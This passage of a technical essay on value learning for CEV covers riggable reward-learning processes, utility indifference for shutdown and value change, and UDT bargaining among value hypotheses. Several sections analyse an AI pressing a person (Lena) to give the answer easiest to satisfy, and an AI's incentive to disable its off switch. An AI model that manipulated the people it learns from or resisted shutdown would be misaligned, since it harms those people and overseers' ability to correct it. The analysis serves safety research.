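E[ later P(v), if the agent does a ] = P(v) now

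Asking Lena honestly satisfies this rule. The probability that she wants roses is equally likely to move to 1 or to 0, so on average it stays at 0.5. Pressing her breaks the rule because the probability is then certain to move to 1.

The rule is not quite strong enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent is about to play chess and a coin toss decides its colour. Normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change this so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded if white wins, so the average doesn't move. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stricter rule from 2015 would forbid this, because it requires the average to stay the same given any fact, including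 that the coin lands heads. He admitted that he didn't know how to build an agent that obeys this rule, and that it might be too strong to be useful.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can shift the average reward function it expects to learn, and unriggable otherwise. They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The chess agent's process is unriggable but can still be manipulated.

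They explain the difference with a child who chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. The right career is worth 10 if it is banking and 1 if it is medicine. If the parents are certain to agree, asking only reveals their answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can influence the process by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother lowers the value by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

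Pressing Lena is wasteful in the same way. Planting roses without speaking to her would produce the same garden and save 1 point, whether she wants roses or vegetables. An AI that judges by its later values presses her anyway, because her answer gives it certainty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be given this flaw by reassigning the reward functions among the possible answers. The best policy then accepts a guaranteed loss according to every reward function the agent might learn.

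They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step lowered the score by 0.1, and the mother's opinion counted as the correct one. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary learner asked her before it collected the money, and scored 9.5. It could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it asked neither. It took the money and rated this at 4.9 because its values were still evenly split, but its true score was −0.1. An agent that fetched the stethoscope immediately scored 0.9.

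The better agent in these tests used a remedy that works for any learning process. It aimed at what the mother would say if it followed a fixed default plan of going to ask her, whether or not it actually went. Armstrong and colleagues compare three ways of telling an AI to maximise a reward function in an envelope. If the function is whatever someone wrote there an hour ago, the AI can't affect its goal. If it is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own goal. If it is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the AI on, the AI can still write in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

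Lena's AI would be instructed to plant what she would have wanted if it had never spoken to her. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes another way to leave the real person alone, in which the agent questions simulated people in its model of the world. It asks each of them to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1 and averages the answers. This protects Lena's answer only if the AI simulates her as she was before it began to influence her.

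CEV raises the same question of timing, because it extrapolates from people as they are. Telling Lena that the soil is poor for vegetables may change what she asks for, but it shouldn't change what she would want if she knew more. Ten years of hearing about roses, however, might change Lena herself, and so change where the extrapolation starts. The designers could prevent that by fixing the starting point at a date before the AI had any influence, but they would then lose whatever people later learned for themselves, except what the procedure could reconstruct.

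An uninfluenceable learning process also has to be designed correctly from the start. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Their remedy requires someone to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Yet designers will want to correct their mistakes, and the AI might use any channel that allows this to steer what it learns.

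### Making the AI indifferent

Armstrong also proposes a cruder remedy that lets people change the AI's values while it runs. It grew out of the problem that an AI has a reason to disable its off switch if it expects someone to use it. Armstrong suggested passing the shutdown signal through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it, and adjusting the AI's utilities so that it values being shut down exactly as much as having the signal blocked. The AI keeps its accurate beliefs about the switch but gains nothing by interfering.

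The same adjustment works for a change of values. Suppose an AI with utility function *u* gets a signal to adopt *v*. Its new utility function is

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the signal is blocked)

The two expected values are constants that the AI calculates at the moment of the change. The first takes away whatever the AI expects to gain by having *v*, and the second gives it what it would have expected if it had kept *u*. Afterwards the AI fully pursues *v*, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't affect which act is best.

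Before hearing from Lena, the AI expects to plant roses and score 5 by its mixed values. If she says "roses", it then expects 10 − 10 + 5 = 5. If she says "vegetables", it expects 6 − 6 + 5 = 5. The AI therefore no longer has a reason to press her for either answer.

But the AI doesn't benefit from asking her either. Asking and pressing each take 1 point off the score, leaving 4, while planting roses at once scores 5. An indifferent AI accepts an answer if given one, but has no incentive to seek it. Armstrong says that designers could add a desire to learn. This would upset the balance, though they could calculate by how much.

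He admits other weaknesses. The AI has no reason to maintain the machinery that changes its values, and it might build assistants without that machinery. It also acts as if its present values were permanent. It currently plans to plant roses, so it would sell all its vegetable seed for almost nothing. If Lena then said "vegetables", it would want to plant them but have no seed. This makes indifference better suited to an AI that people need to be able to correct or stop than to one that has to find out what humanity would want.

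### When the AI treats its own choice as evidence

So far, the AI's own choice has given it no evidence about Lena. Now suppose the town trained it on thousands of decisions by people much like her. Whichever garden it has picked without asking, its pick has matched what the resident would want on reflection 80% of the time. The AI now judges each hypothesis where that hypothesis is true, as it should. Lena will answer honestly if the AI asks.

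An EDT agent conditions on its choice. If it plants roses without asking, there is an 80% chance that Lena wants them, so planting scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking still scores 7, because the decision to ask is no evidence about what she wants, so the agent plants the roses. A CDT agent reasons that planting roses can't affect what Lena wants. It keeps the probability at 0.5, scores planting at 5, and asks. An FDT agent also asks, because the match between its choice and Lena's wishes comes from the training data, and her wishes don't depend on the AI's decision procedure.

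The EDT agent hasn't put any pressure on Lena, but it has still favoured the answer that is easier to satisfy. It would skip the question whenever its choices were more than 70% reliable. Above 80%, it would refuse to ask even if asking carried no penalty.

Defenders of EDT can adapt their reply to the smoking lesion problem, replacing the craving with the inclination that the AI got from its training. Suppose the AI notices that it is leaning towards roses. The probability that Lena wants them is then 0.8 whatever the AI does next. Planting roses scores 8, but asking scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2. If the AI leans towards vegetables, planting them scores 4.8 and asking scores 5.8. Asking is therefore the better choice under both EDT and CDT. Before the AI took note of its inclination, the EDT agent was comparing 8 for planting roses with 7 for asking, and only the 8 included the evidence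 from that inclination.

This reply is convincing for an AI that can detect its inclination before it acts, provided that the act adds no further evidence. It doesn't help an AI that discovers its inclination only by choosing. Such an AI could treat its own habits as evidence about human values and become more confident each time it acted on them. Designers who want to use EDT would therefore need to make the AI good at observing its own workings, or have it choose a policy before it has any inclination to observe, although updateless value learning also has difficulties.

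### When it pays to refine one's values

The EDT agent refuses a free answer, even though the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility. Good's guarantee can fail if the agent's acts bear on the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, as they do here. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a result similar to Good's for an agent that stops to think about what it values.

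They describe this thinking as dividing an option into more specific versions and working out what each is worth. Suppose Lena is deciding for herself and rates a rose garden at 7. She hasn't considered whether it should be a wild, scented one or a formal one. She expects that on reflection she would rate one of these at 9 and the other at 5, but she doesn't know which. If she orders "a rose garden" now, she is equally likely to get either, for an average of 7. If she thinks first, she can order the one she rates at 9.

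The proof compares the better version with the average. If the two versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and the first has probability *p*, then

max(u₁, u₂) ≥ p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂

The two sides are equal only if u₁ = u₂, or if *p* makes the better version certain. London and Mohseni conclude that free reflection on one of the agent's best options has positive expected value under three conditions. The agent must be uncertain how the versions will compare, so that an exact tie has probability zero. The decision to reflect must not be evidence about anything. And the agent's present rating of an option must equal the average rating it expects to give after reflection.

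Lena rates the two gardens by the values she will have after thinking, the same standard that led the AI to press her. The last condition makes this standard safe here, because it requires that she not expect thinking to raise or lower her ratings on average. If she expected a persuasive salesman to make her rate every garden at 9, her later ratings would also be higher, but she would know this in advance and the condition would fail. The condition plays a similar role to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to reflect, but it assumes that nobody is steering the reflection.

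Reflection usually takes time, so London and Mohseni also deduct a fixed amount from the agent's gain for each round. If the gains shrink with each round, the agent should stop when the next gain would be smaller than the deduction. For instance, if three rounds would gain Lena 2, 1.2 and 0.5, and the deduction is 1 per round, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 1.2. An extrapolation procedure can't apply this rule as easily, because the person whose values it extrapolates doesn't pay for the extra computation.

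Thinking about the options in more detail can also remove a conflict between values. London and Mohseni show that when two options are each better by a different value, a version of one of them may be best by both. In Lena's corner, it might be a kitchen garden with climbing roses on the walls. Suppose this scores 10 if she wants roses and 6 if she wants vegetables. Planting it without asking is then worth 8, compared with 7 for asking and planting one or the other. An AI that judges each hypothesis where it is true would plant it without asking her. An AI that judges by its later values would still press her to say "roses", because that scores 9.

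## Why an AI that never updates has trouble learning values

An AI that judges each value hypothesis only where it is true will ask Lena which garden she wants and then plant it. This works because the rose hypothesis gives no score to roses in a world where Lena wants vegetables. But some values apply to every possible world. Lena may love roses so much that she wants them even in worlds where she would have preferred vegetables. An AI that allows for such values and follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may plant roses whatever she says.

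*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) presents the problem as a conflict between two reasonable aims. Designers who worry about self-modification have reason to prefer UDT, because under certain assumptions a UDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself, while updating agents often do. Designers also need the AI to learn human values, because they can't write those values down. But learning looks like updating, and a UDT agent always evaluates policies by its starting beliefs.

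The usual reply is that a UDT agent can learn without updating, because it will choose a policy of responding to the evidence if that policy is best. An example is the policy of building Ruth a pond only if she goes to the reservoir. Demski gives one case where this reply works and a very similar one where it fails.

### Puppies and rainbows

Suppose designers know that people value either only puppies or only rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. The AI will learn which is true within three seconds of starting up, and can then fill the universe with either. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows. Puppies are harder to make, so a universe full of them is worth only 90 to people who value puppies. The wrong choice is worth 0.

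| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make the opposite of what people value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT agent chooses the last policy. When it finds that people value puppies it makes puppies, just as an agent that updates would.

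Now suppose that both hypotheses are nosy. A nosy value hypothesis also cares what happens in worlds where a different hypothesis is true. If people value puppies, they value them in the puppy world, where they actually live, and equally in the rainbow world, where people would have valued rainbows. The same goes for rainbows. Each policy now gets a score for what it does in both worlds:

| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected value |
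|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 90 + 90 = 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 |
| Make the opposite of what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT agent now makes rainbows whatever it observes, even if it is certain that people value only puppies.

A UDT agent sets its policy for the puppy world using its starting beliefs, under which puppies there are worth 0.5 × 90 = 45 and rainbows there are worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The 50 comes entirely from the possibility that people value rainbows. Once the AI is in the puppy world, it knows that they don't, but a UDT agent keeps counting that possibility at its original probability.

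The hypotheses don't have to be this nosy to cause trouble. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis values rainbows in the puppy world at only a fraction *k* of their value at home. A UDT agent will still make rainbows in the puppy world if

P(rainbows) × 100k > P(puppies) × 90

With even odds, *k* has to be above 0.9, which may seem unlikely. But if the designers gave the puppy hypothesis a probability of only 0.1, any *k* above 0.1 is enough. This is worrying for CEV because human values are complicated, so the correct account of them will probably start with a low probability. This can happen even if the puppy hypothesis isn't nosy at all.

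### How values can reach into other worlds

In Demski's model, each statement is either true or false in a given possible world, and a utility function gives each world a score. The AI has a single utility function, which scores a world by its number of puppies if people there value puppies, and by its number of rainbows if they value rainbows. It may therefore seem impossible for a value to depend on what happens in a world that isn't real, because the function appears to count only the puppies in the world it is scoring.

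However, one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or carefully work out what the AI would have done there. Mathematical facts are even harder to exclude. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them describe close approximations of both worlds, including what the AI's program does in each. Demski calls such facts "windows to other worlds". A utility function can depend on them even if the other worlds don't exist. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor discovered this problem and called these utility functions nosy neighbours.

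Designers could assign zero probability to every nosy hypothesis, but Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. For example, someone might care about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, even when no computer is running it. Similarly, someone who thinks slavery is wrong might want it abolished even in a world where everyone, including that person, approved of it. If people have such values, an AI that started by ruling them out could never learn them.

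The same problem can arise when people care only about their own world. Suppose that in the puppy world, a powerful being predicts what the AI would have done in the rainbow world, and creates or destroys puppies accordingly. Someone who wants puppies only in their own world then has a reason to care about the AI's policy for the rainbow world. That reason comes from a belief about how the worlds affect each other, so restricting the AI's values wouldn't remove it.

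### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Demski's proposed fix is to treat the value hypotheses as parties to a negotiation and apply John Nash's solution for bargaining between people. The solution starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. It excludes options that leave any party worse off than this, then picks the remaining option with the highest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

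In Geometric UDT, the disagreement point is what each hypothesis would get from an updateful agent, which revises its beliefs and then acts on them. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) notes that a disagreement point can be a threat but doesn't have to be, and here it isn't one. As the evidence for a hypothesis grows, an updateful agent does more of what that hypothesis favours, so the true hypothesis usually starts the negotiation in a good position. The AI then picks the policy π with the highest

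product over all i of [ E(U | Hᵢ, π) − E(U | Hᵢ, π_b) ]

Each Hᵢ is a value hypothesis, and π_b is the updateful agent's policy. The bracket is therefore what Hᵢ gains from the bargain.

The formula needs the rule that no hypothesis may end up with a loss. In the nosy example, an AI that made nothing would give the puppy hypothesis a loss of 90 and the rainbow hypothesis a loss of 100. Multiplying two losses gives a positive number, 9,000, so without the rule the AI would choose to make nothing. A commenter on the post spotted this flaw in the formula as written.

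With Demski's numbers, an updateful agent makes what people value, so the puppy hypothesis starts with 90 and the rainbow hypothesis with 100. No trade can help one hypothesis without hurting the other, because turning 1% of either universe from rainbows into puppies always adds 0.9 for the puppy hypothesis and takes 1 from the rainbow hypothesis. The AI can stay with the updateful policy and make puppies for people who value puppies. But making the opposite of what people value also gives the hypotheses 90 and 100, so the formula doesn't distinguish between the two policies. The designers would have to add a rule that the AI keeps its starting policy in a tie.

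Trade helps if each world is better suited to what the other hypothesis favours. Suppose the puppy world can yield either 60 of puppy value or 150 of rainbow value, and the rainbow world can yield either 90 of puppy value or 100 of rainbow value. Both hypotheses are fully nosy and equally likely.

| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected value | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
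| Make what people value (the starting point) | 60 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 150 | 0 | 75 | excluded |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 250 | 125 | excluded |
| Swap: rainbows in the puppy world, puppies in the rainbow world | 90 | 150 | 120 | 30 × 50 = 1,500 |

An updateful agent doesn't make the swap, so it gets 60 for the puppy hypothesis and 100 for the rainbow hypothesis. An ordinary UDT agent makes only rainbows, because that has an expected value of 125 and the swap has 120. This leaves the puppy hypothesis with nothing. Under the bargain, the AI chooses the swap, which gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 150. The swap is still the best choice under the bargain if the AI can divide each universe between puppies and rainbows in any proportion.

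The bargain's result is Pareto-optimal, which means no other policy would make one hypothesis better off without making another worse off. By a known theorem, any such policy also maximises expected utility under some prior. Here the swap would be the best policy for an ordinary UDT agent that started with a probability of about 0.53 to 0.71 that people value puppies. Demski calls such a prior fair, in contrast to the honest prior of 0.5. So the AI still acts like a UDT agent, but with a prior that keeps it from completely ignoring any hypothesis.

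Demski also gives a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. This makes the result depend less on how designers divide up the possibilities. If they listed the rainbow hypothesis twice in slightly different words, the first formula would count its gain twice, and an AI that could divide the universes would turn about 6% of the rainbow world from puppies back into rainbows. With the second formula, each copy gets half the probability, so the duplication makes no difference.

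The swap is also disturbing because, in the puppy world, people who value puppies get a universe full of rainbows. Their compensation is that the AI would have made puppies if people had valued rainbows. If they care about that other world as much as the hypothesis assumes, they are better off. But if they care only about their own world, their utility falls from 60 to 0. The guarantee that nobody loses therefore depends on the AI correctly judging how much people care about worlds other than their own.

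Designers could protect against this by adding a third hypothesis that people value puppies only in their own world. If the AI couldn't tell the two puppy hypotheses apart, it would have to treat them the same way. The swap would then take the new hypothesis from 60 to 0, so the bargain would exclude the swap.

### Whether making only rainbows is a mistake

One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer. If every world matters equally under both hypotheses, it makes no difference which world the AI is in, and rainbows are easier to make. On this view, the answer looks wrong only because real people want to follow a process they trust to decide between puppies and rainbows, rather than weigh probabilities about some fixed right answer, and an AI built properly would follow that process too.

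Demski replied that the answer depends on what the even odds represent. If they are the best description of what people want, the AI should make rainbows. If they represent uncertainty about people's true values, the AI should serve those true values. Demski added that Geometric UDT is known to be better according to people's true values, whatever they turn out to be.

This last claim is true when the bargain is compared with an updateful agent, because no hypothesis does worse under the bargain, but not when it is compared with ordinary UDT. In Demski's own example, people with nosy rainbow values get 200 if the AI always makes rainbows and only 100 from the bargain. Like insurance, the bargain gives up 100 in one case to avoid losing 90 in the other, which lowers the expected value from 100 to 95. In an earlier draft of the reply, posted beneath it, Demski comes close to accepting the commenter's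 point.

For CEV, the insurance seems worth having. The even odds describe what the designers knew before they switched the AI on, while CEV is supposed to act on what people would want. An AI that made rainbows for people who would want only puppies would do well under the designers' prior but fail everyone else. The commenter's trusted process is also close to what CEV proposes, since extrapolation is a process for deciding such questions. But the AI will be uncertain about the result until it has run the procedure, and the result could be nosy. The AI would still have to decide how much weight to give to results that the procedure could have produced but didn't.

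Another commenter suggested changing the AI's goal so that it tries to make its own output match the values it observes, rather than to make things right in every possible world. This brings back the first table, and with it ordinary value learning. But the AI would ignore nosy values even if people really had them, and would miss trades like the swap. It would also still be vulnerable to nosiness that comes from beliefs, such as the being that creates or destroys puppies. If people care only slightly about worlds that aren't real, though, the change gives up little and is much simpler than a negotiation.

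### Hypotheses that want opposite things

The bargain can also fail when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the designers add two more hypotheses to the trading example. On one, people love statues, and on the other, they hate them just as much. Any policy that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount, so policies that lower neither score leave both gains at zero. The formula multiplies all the gains together, so the product is zero too. The swap still gives 30 to the puppy hypothesis and 50 to the rainbow hypothesis, but the formula no longer ranks it above the starting point.

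Demski confirmed in reply to a commenter that one such pair is enough to cause this. The problem is worse if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because then no policy can do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to consider a very broad range of functions. The AI might instead look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values. Nobody has yet said how to choose the coalition without already knowing a good deal about what people value.

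This failure is less dangerous than the one the bargain was meant to repair. If the negotiation breaks down and the AI falls back on the updateful policy, it still makes puppies for people who value puppies. But it loses the gains from trade, and with them some of the stability that made UDT attractive. An agent that could see the swap but whose rule didn't recommend it might have a reason to adopt a different rule.

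### When the starting beliefs are poor

A UDT agent relies on its starting beliefs more heavily than other agents do, because it never updates them. Demski and colleagues show when this matters with a variation on counterfactual mugging. In the original problem, a predictor asks you for $10 if a coin lands heads, and pays you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid on heads. In the variation, the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the predictor shows you some tosses of the same coin before the one that counts.

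If the coin then lands tails, she has to work out what you would have done on heads. In version A, she considers only what you would have done after seeing the same demonstration. Let *h* be the probability of heads, given what you saw. A policy of paying after this demonstration is worth having if

(1 − h) × $100 > h × $10

which is true when *h* is below 10/11. If nine of ten demonstration tosses landed heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 10/12, so a UDT agent pays. If all ten landed heads, it is 11/12, so the agent refuses. The agent has in effect learned from the demonstration.

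In version B, the predictor considers every demonstration you might have seen and gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. Refusing to pay after ten heads now lowers your chance of getting the $100 after any other demonstration. A UDT agent therefore ignores the evidence and pays every time, as if the coin were fair.

So a UDT agent acts as if it had updated on an observation when its choice after that observation makes almost no difference to how likely the other possibilities are or how well things go in them. Unlike the second puppies and rainbows table, the first meets this condition, because what the AI does in the puppy world has no effect on the rainbow hypothesis.

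Whether a UDT agent learns therefore depends on how many connections between worlds its prior contains. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that a realistic prior will contain too many. An agent that knows little at the start needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to a huge range of worlds, including bizarre ones. Demski imagines a world ruled by lizards who greatly reward any agent whose policy on Earth is to update. If the reward is worth $1 million and the agent gives this world a starting probability of 1%, the expected reward is $10,000. That is far more than the $45 the agent would expect to earn from an ordinary counterfactual mugging, so it refuses to pay on Earth. It keeps refusing even when it is certain that it isn't in the lizards' world.

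Lizards who rewarded an AI for ignoring what people want would be a much greater problem for value learning. Limiting how large utilities can be might weaken such rewards. But as a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out, the lizards could give a single reward for behaving a certain way in every world, and that reward would then apply in full to what the AI does on Earth.

An AI that has to learn mathematical facts by thinking has an even worse starting point. A logical inductor learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements through a market-like process, and Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The plan that looks best to it at first may therefore be close to arbitrary, so it has little reason to follow that plan later. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps, but they haven't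 found conditions that guarantee it.

Demski's 2024 essay also considers a predictor who comes back every week. She tossed a coin once, and you lost. She now asks for $100 a week forever, and says that if you had won, she would have paid you $10,000 for each week you would have paid her after losing. A UDT agent evaluates every week's request the same way as the first, so it always pays. Many people who would pay once would feel foolish still paying in the hundredth week.

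One response is to require what Demski calls eventual learning. At each moment, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. For instance, an agent might always use its beliefs from a year ago. It would stop paying for the old coin after a year, but it would still pay when the predictor tossed a new one. It would also eventually stop worrying about the lizards.

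An agent like this is unstable because it has a reason to rewrite itself. It currently believes that it would gain from a commitment to keep paying, but it knows that it will drop the commitment in a year. Demski replied in 2024 that no theorem showed UDT to be more stable. Theorems of that kind appeared the following year, but they assume that the agent doesn't underrate its own future choices. An agent with a very poor prior might well underrate them, and Demski suspects that it would rewrite itself out of ignorance. Designers may therefore have to accept some instability with either approach.

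### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can also leave out a possibility altogether, a fault that Macé, Clifton and Kollin examine in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice is one driver, and the other predicts her choice perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash.

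Alice's best policy is to keep going whatever the other driver does. The other driver foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0. But Alice has never considered that some drivers might keep going no matter what she does. If the probability of such a driver is *p*, then never swerving scores −10*p*. Swerving whenever the other driver keeps going scores −1, because an ordinary driver will predict this and keep going. Swerving is the better policy if *p* is above 1/10.

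Suppose Alice sees the other car keep coming, and only then thinks of reckless drivers. If she is closed-minded, she follows her original policy and may crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to reckless drivers at the start, and follows the policy that is best by this revised prior. At a probability of 1/2 she swerves, because swerving gives −1 and going straight gives an expected −5. At 1/20 she keeps going, because the expected payoff of going straight rises to −0.5. She does so even though she can see the car coming, because she has revised her prior without updating on what she sees. An updateful driver would swerve in both cases.

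This makes her exploitable. If Alice would settle on 1/2, an ordinary driver can keep going on purpose to make her think of reckless drivers, and she will swerve and get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that in some games no policy is both safe from such tricks and optimal under the revised prior. They prefer to accept the risk, because if Alice refused to reconsider, she would also crash into every driver who really was reckless.

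Open-mindedness could help the AI that gave no probability to the idea that Ruth wants company. When a programmer mentioned this, the AI would work out what probability it should have given the idea from the beginning, and then reconsider its policy for the park. The programmer wouldn't have to install a patch against the AI's wishes.

Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about values as well as facts. They also describe why an open-minded agent might prefer to become closed-minded, for example because it expects new ideas to give it preferences it doesn't now endorse. A value learner that treated its current hypotheses as a complete account of what matters could see the bandstand as such an idea. And since mentioning a possibility can change what an open-minded AI does, people could try to steer it by choosing which possibilities to mention.

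Demski extends open-mindedness to uncertainty about which prior is right. Suppose researchers had discovered the correct human utility function and could build a UDT agent to maximise it. They would still have to give it a prior, and people don't know their own prior exactly. If there were two candidate priors, and acting on a mixture of them would be catastrophic according to the correct one, the researchers would want the AI to find out which was correct and then use it. This has the same form as the puppies and rainbows problem, and Demski thinks the hypotheses in the bargain could also be rival priors.

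The result then depends on what counts as a separate hypothesis. In the 2024 essay, Demski applied bargaining to a case where a predictor asks you for payment five times over the same coin toss. You start with $500, and the two parties are the branch where you lost the toss and the branch where you won. Paying twice leaves $300 in the losing branch and $20,500 in the winning branch, and the product of these amounts, 6.15 million, is higher than for any other number of payments. But this calculation sets the disagreement point at $0. If it were instead the $500 that an updateful agent would get in each branch, any payment would make the losing branch worse off, and the agent would never pay.

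*Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, suggests that designers make the choice explicit by dividing the possible worlds into groups that represent what the AI might turn out to value. The bargain would take place between groups. If all worlds are in one group, the AI follows ordinary UDT, and if the groups are small enough, it acts just like an updateful agent. Heads and tails would normally belong to the same group, so the AI would pay the predictor the $10. Worlds where Lena wants roses and worlds where she wants vegetables would be in different groups, so the AI couldn't sacrifice one to benefit the other.

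Designers would still have to supply the prior. Demski counts this as a disadvantage of UDT, because causal and evidential agents need only their current beliefs (and, for causal agents, some knowledge of causes). The designers of a UDT agent also have to decide what it should be uncertain about at the start, including which mathematical facts. For CEV, this decision covers the result of the extrapolation procedure, a mathematical fact about people that nobody has yet computed.

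## Reading people's values from choices when their decision rule is unknown

An AI that carries out CEV has to learn much of what people value from their choices, but a choice also depends on the person's beliefs, abilities and way of deciding. The LessWrong post *Value uncertainty* gives the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, whose loss to Deep Blue could mean that he valued losing or that he didn't know how to win. The post lists a person's decision theory among the unknowns that cause this ambiguity.

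Nobody is in doubt about Kasparov, because we already know what chess players want. Voting is harder to interpret.

### Two readings of one vote

Suppose Ruth votes in a regional election. Voting costs her 1 in time and trouble, a win for her candidate is worth 1,000 to her, and her vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result. Let *v* be any value she finds in the act of voting itself. Voting is worth her while if

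v + (increase in the chance of winning × 1,000) ≥ 1

An AI that assumes Ruth is a causal reasoner counts only the effects of her own vote. Those are worth 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1, which is 0.9 less than what she gives up by voting. Since she voted anyway, the AI has to infer that *v* is at least 0.9, perhaps because she feels a duty to vote or enjoys the outing.

Another AI assumes that Ruth sees herself as one of many like-minded people who tend to decide alike. If she votes, the others probably will too, so she treats voting as raising her candidate's chances by 1 in 100. The benefit is then 10, so *v* can be 0. EDT supports this reasoning, and so does FDT if the others use much the same decision procedure.

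The gap widens if Ruth also votes in a downpour, when the cost rises to 5.

| | Ruth counts only what her vote causes | Ruth counts like-minded voters too |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of voting | 0.1 | 10 |
| Least value in the act itself, if she votes when the cost is 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Least value in the act itself, if she also votes when the cost is 5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| What an extra vote that decides nothing is worth to her on a dry day | at least 3.9 | −1, if *v* is 0 |

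Both readings predict that Ruth will vote next time, rain or shine, but they have different implications when the AI extrapolates her values. Suppose it can work out what the region's people would want without holding elections. On the second reading, it can close the polling stations and save Ruth some trouble. On the first, she would lose something she loves, and the AI should keep them open even when the votes decide nothing. If the pleasure didn't wear off, a pointless ballot every week would be worth at least 3.9 × 52 = 203 a year to her on the first reading, whereas on the second she would lose 52 a year.

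The AI may not know what a win is worth to Ruth either. If it assumes that she finds no value in voting itself, her vote on a dry day implies that a win is worth at least 10,000 to her on the causal reading, but at least 100 on the other. The difference matters if the AI gives strong wishes more weight than weak ones, as Yudkowsky first proposed.

The AI could instead treat the vote as a slip. Systems that learn from choices commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula:

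P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, a causal reasoner who found no value in voting would still vote 29% of the time. But the chance of her voting in ten elections in a row would be about 1 in 250,000, so an AI that saw her do so would again suppose that she loves voting. The formula doesn't specify how the person calculates expected utility, so an AI that assumes noise must still assume a decision theory.

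The same thing can happen with other wrong assumptions about how people choose. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fits the behaviour of drivers with limited attention using a model that assumes their attention is unlimited, but lets the model add a reward for driving over ice to improve the fit. A driver who hadn't noticed the ice could then appear to enjoy driving over it.

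### Why watching for longer is not enough

The AI can test its two readings of Ruth by seeing whether she votes in a year when her candidate stands unopposed, since nobody's vote can then change the result. She probably will if she loves voting, and probably won't if she votes only for the sake of the result.

Ruth stays at home, which counts against a general love of voting. But this also fits a third reading, in which she counts only what her own vote causes and loves voting in contested elections. Suppose the AI starts with probabilities of 0.45 for a general love of voting, 0.45 for like-minded reasoning and 0.1 for a love of contested elections. If staying at home has a probability of 0.1 on the first hypothesis and 0.9 on the other two, Bayes' rule gives updated probabilities of 0.08, 0.75 and 0.17. Like-minded reasoning is still 4.5 times as probable as a love of contested elections,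 and no further observation will change that ratio as long as the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this matters for preferences, though it would hardly matter in physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for prediction. An AI acts on the values it infers, and Ruth will miss contested elections under one hypothesis but not the other.

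Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such alternatives always exist. They call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour a planner, which includes the person's reasoning, biases and decision theory. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the planner and the values from it. But any policy is compatible with any values, because a planner could ignore the values and produce that policy regardless. The proof is trivial, but it applies even to an AI that knows exactly what Ruth would do in every situation.

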